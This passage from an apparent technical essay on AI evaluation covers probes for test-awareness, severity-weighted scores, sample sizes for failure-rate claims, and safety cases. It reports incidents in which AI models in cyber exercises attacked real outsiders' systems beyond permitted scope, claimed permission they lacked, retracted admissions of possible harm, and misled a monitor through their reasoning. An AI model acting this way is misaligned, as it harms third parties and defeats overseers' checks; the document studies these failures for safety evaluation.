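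Even the improved probe supports only a modest claim. All the conversational test prompts came from one dataset, so the probe may have learned to recognise that dataset. The probe also classified all 920 prompts from two collections of safety tests as ordinary use. Devbunova concludes that such probes can give false confidence. The same doubt applies to the study of six models, which compared benchmark questions with real chats.

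An earlier paper, *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025), tried to exclude some of these shortcuts by comparing its probes with random probes and with simple rules based on prompt length or special tokens. The choice of threshold also matters. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) set its threshold by maximising Youden's J, the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate, which treats a one-point rise in false alarms as offset by a one-point rise in detections. That is reasonable for studying whether the information exists, but not for a monitor run on millions of mostly ordinary conversations.

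### Claims that a model has some internal model of the world

The claim that a model represents something about a situation needs to meet a lower standard. It is enough that a probe recovers facts about a story better than every trivial baseline, and that a control shows the probe isn't doing the tracking itself. The probe need not get any whole situation right. T5's probe in the TextWorld games easily beat the baselines, although it got barely half of the whole states right.

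The same experiment can therefore support one claim and not another. If a probe told tests from ordinary use with an AUC of 0.7, that would be good evidence that models represent some difference between them, provided format had been ruled out as the explanation. The same score would be far too low for a monitor, because the probe would rank a random test prompt and a random ordinary prompt in the wrong order three times in ten.

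A test that edits the activations would strengthen the claim, and Heidari and colleagues ran one on four of their models. Pushing activations along the probe's direction made the models more likely to write that they were being tested, by 0.2 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3. So the direction affects what the models write, even though its natural variation hardly predicts their output.

### When one fact outweighs nineteen

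A model that gets 19 of 20 facts right has a per-fact accuracy of 95%. That is a fair description if the missed fact is the colour of a door, but not if it is "these systems are real", because the other 19 facts then hardly matter.

Anthropic's September 2026 assessment of its cybersecurity incidents describes several such cases. In these tests, language models had to retrieve hidden information from a fictional target. According to the prompts, they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. Four models broke into outsiders' systems. Most of their other beliefs about the exercise were presumably correct, since they worked on it competently for many hours.

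Was this a failure to represent the fact or a failure to act on it? The answer differs between the models.

One internal research model seems mostly to have been wrong about whether its surroundings were real. After long testing, it concluded that the internet it had reached was a complete replica. It stopped when it later recognised a real company, but in reruns from that point it stopped within ten steps only 5.5% of the time. When researchers began its reasoning with a statement that the surroundings were real, it stopped every time, and when the statement said they were simulated, it never stopped. Its behaviour depended on whether it took its surroundings to be real, so a correct and definite representation would probably have prevented the harm.

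When asked whether its target was a real company, Claude Opus 4.7 said yes 89% of the time, but it also said 75% of the time that it had permission. Its behaviour depended on permission. Evidence that the company was real barely changed how often the model acted against it (67%, compared with 69% without the evidence), while a notice that access was not permitted cut the rate to 23% and an explicit message from the user cut it to zero. The model would have passed a test that covered only whether the systems were real. Its answers were also inconsistent, because when asked who had given permission, it conceded every time that nobody had.

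Claude Mythos 5 is the hardest case. Fresh copies of the model, shown the outputs of its session one at a time, classified 79% of them as evidence of a real system. During the session, the model clearly interpreted the evidence that way in only 1% of its steps. It could recognise that the system was real but didn't apply that ability in context, which suggests a failure to represent the situation.

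Other evidence suggests a failure to act. When one decision was rerun with stronger evidence that the situation was real, the share of reruns in which the model said its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the model still went beyond its permitted targets in about 45% of reruns. Only an unambiguous statement that a system was live on the public internet stopped it from taking its original route, and in 22% of those reruns it then looked for a simulated alternative. Tools that translate activations into words showed signs of "this is real" in 19% of the steps where the model called its surroundings simulated. Anthropic treats that result as weak evidence because the tools can produce false descriptions.

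With mixed evidence, "unknown" would have been a defensible answer, though both readings assume that the model had to settle the question. That answer would have been enough reason to stop, because a model should leave alone a system that might belong to a stranger. On this view, Mythos 5 needed a rule to stop when such a fact is unsettled more than it needed the correct label. When asked why it was continuing despite having admitted some chance of real harm, it stopped or reduced its actions in only 7% of cases and withdrew the admission in 56%.

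A test therefore needs separate scores for whether the model recognises the fact, whether it admits uncertainty, and whether its actions change when the fact does. The position of the fact also matters. A reminder of which systems were in scope stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of reruns when it came immediately before the next step, but in 40% when it came three steps earlier. A test that always states the critical fact last would overstate how well the model acts on it.

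### Weighting errors by severity

One can build the importance of facts into the score. Let $e_i$ be 1 if the model gets fact $i$ wrong and 0 otherwise, and let $w_i$ be the harm that could follow from that error. The severity-weighted score is

$$W = 1 - \frac{\sum_i w_i e_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

With equal weights, the weighted score is per-fact accuracy. If 19 facts have a weight of 1 and "these systems are real" has a weight of 100, a model that misses only that fact scores 0.16, while a model that misses only one of the others scores 0.99. The weight can also depend on the direction of the error, because mistaking a simulation for reality wastes some effort, while mistaking reality for a simulation can harm people.

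The average of $W$ over many situations can still mislead. A model that misses the critical fact in one situation out of a hundred has the same average, about 0.992, as a model that misses one trivial fact every time. That is simply what a weight of 100 means, but few people would accept the exchange. Rabanser and colleagues run into this with their own safety score, which is

$$R_{\text{Saf}} = 1 - P(\text{violation}) \cdot E[\text{severity} \mid \text{violation}]$$

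with severities of 0.25, 0.5 and 1 for low, medium and high. An agent that commits a severe violation in 1% of tasks scores 0.99, and so does one that commits a minor violation in 4%. They keep this score out of their overall average and treat any decline in safety as a hard constraint, because averaging would hide rare catastrophes.

The scale from 0.25 to 1 is also narrow. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) notes that severity is often heavy-tailed for agents, meaning that most failures are harmless and a few are catastrophic. Suppose one run in a thousand does 10,000 times as much harm as an ordinary failure. A test of 100 runs would miss such a run about nine times in ten, and the average harm it measured would then leave out nearly all of the expected harm. For critical facts, it is safer to require an exact match and use weights only for the rest.

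One objection is that people choose the weights after the fact, and someone who can choose weights freely can make almost any model look good or bad. Everybody now knows that a model should notice when its surroundings are real, but Anthropic acknowledges that its testing before release had never included an exercise with mixed signals and no permitted solution.

The second part of the objection has a fairly good answer. Testers can fix the weights before they see any results, and base each weight on what the model would do if it had that fact wrong. For example, they can work out before any accident that an agent able to delete files needs to know which files are backups. Testers can also publish the results for each fact, so that others can apply different weights and check whether the ranking of models changes. If one model does better than another on every fact, it ranks higher whatever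 the weights are.

Some facts are critical in almost any task, such as whether the systems are real, whether the agent has permission, whether an action can be undone and whom it affects. A list of these would have covered the 2026 incidents. But it can't cover a danger that nobody has thought of, and a weighted score doesn't show whether the model missed a fact that isn't on the list.

### How many tests a strict claim needs

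Suppose a model gets the critical facts right in all of $n$ independent tests. Its true failure rate could still be above zero. If the rate is $r$, the chance of seeing no failure is $(1-r)^n$. Setting this to 0.05 gives the highest rate that the tests leave open at 95% confidence:

$$r = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 20, which is 2.996.

| Failure rate to exclude | Tests needed, without a single failure |
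|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.001% | about 300,000 |

The last row corresponds to the strictest level of an industrial safety standard that Rabanser and colleagues cite. They also cite aviation's target of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Confirming that target by testing alone would take about three billion hours without a failure. If one failure occurs during testing, excluding a failure rate of 1% takes about 470 tests instead of 299.

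What counts as one test is easy to get wrong. A hundred stories with 20 facts each contain 2,000 facts, but errors within a story are related, so a perfect result excludes only a failure rate above about 3% of stories. Repeated attempts have the same problem. Rabanser and colleagues ran 26 customer-service tasks five times each. If a model passed all 130 attempts, the formula would give a rate of 2.3%, but only for further attempts at the same tasks. For new tasks of the same kind, 26 is the relevant number, and the limit is about 11%. (They used only 26 of the original 50 tasks because other researchers had found errors in the rest, which would have made a perfect score meaningless.)

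The formula also applies to monitors. Zhang and colleagues' probe caught all 37 false claims at its most sensitive setting, but its true miss rate could still be about 8%. The formula applies separately to each kind of situation, so a thousand ordinary stories provide little evidence about double moves if only five contain one.

A small number of runs can be enough to show that a problem exists. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns a separate evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute, in which Mythos 5 took actions beyond the permitted scope in 9 of 43 runs, or 21% (confidence interval roughly 10% to 36%). If all 43 runs had stayed within scope, the true rate could still have been as high as about 7%.

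### Combining claims in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It usually depends on several claims. A developer might argue that an agent rarely mistakes a real system for a simulated one, that a monitor catches most of the actions resulting from such mistakes, and that the agent lacks the skill to do serious damage before somebody stops it. Each claim needs its own score, and a high score for one can't substitute for a score on another.

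If the argument needs several claims to be true together, their failure rates add up in the worst case. If five claims each fail at most 1% of the time, the whole argument can fail up to 5% of the time. The chances that the limits themselves are wrong also add up, so with five limits at 95% confidence, the chance that at least one is wrong can be as high as 25%. Keeping that chance to 5% means testing each limit at 99% confidence, which raises the number of tests without a failure needed to support a 1% limit from 299 to 459.

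Independent safeguards are more favourable, because harm then requires all of them to fail. If an agent misjudges its surroundings in 1% of sessions and a monitor misses 10% of harmful sessions, it is tempting to multiply and get 0.1%. The correct formula is

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{misjudges}) \cdot P(\text{monitor misses} \mid \text{misjudges})$$

and the second factor can be much larger than the monitor's average miss rate. Anthropic later ran one of its monitors on the transcript of the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because it read the model's reasoning and accepted that everything was simulated. When the researchers removed the reasoning, it flagged about 50%. Had this monitor been running at the time, the model's mistake would probably have misled it too. Testers should therefore measure the monitor on sessions in which the model has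 already gone wrong, not on a general sample of bad behaviour.

A developer may also want to make two claims in a safety case that can undermine each other, namely that a model reliably recognises real systems and that it behaves in tests as it would in real use because it can't tell the difference. The first claim requires nearly the same ability that the second requires the model to lack, so strong evidence for one is evidence against the other.

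The developer could argue instead that the model behaves well whether or not it thinks its surroundings are real. Anthropic's results do not yet support that. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in 31% and 33% of 150 runs, compared with 82% for Mythos 5. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. The results can't show how often these models would call a real system simulated.
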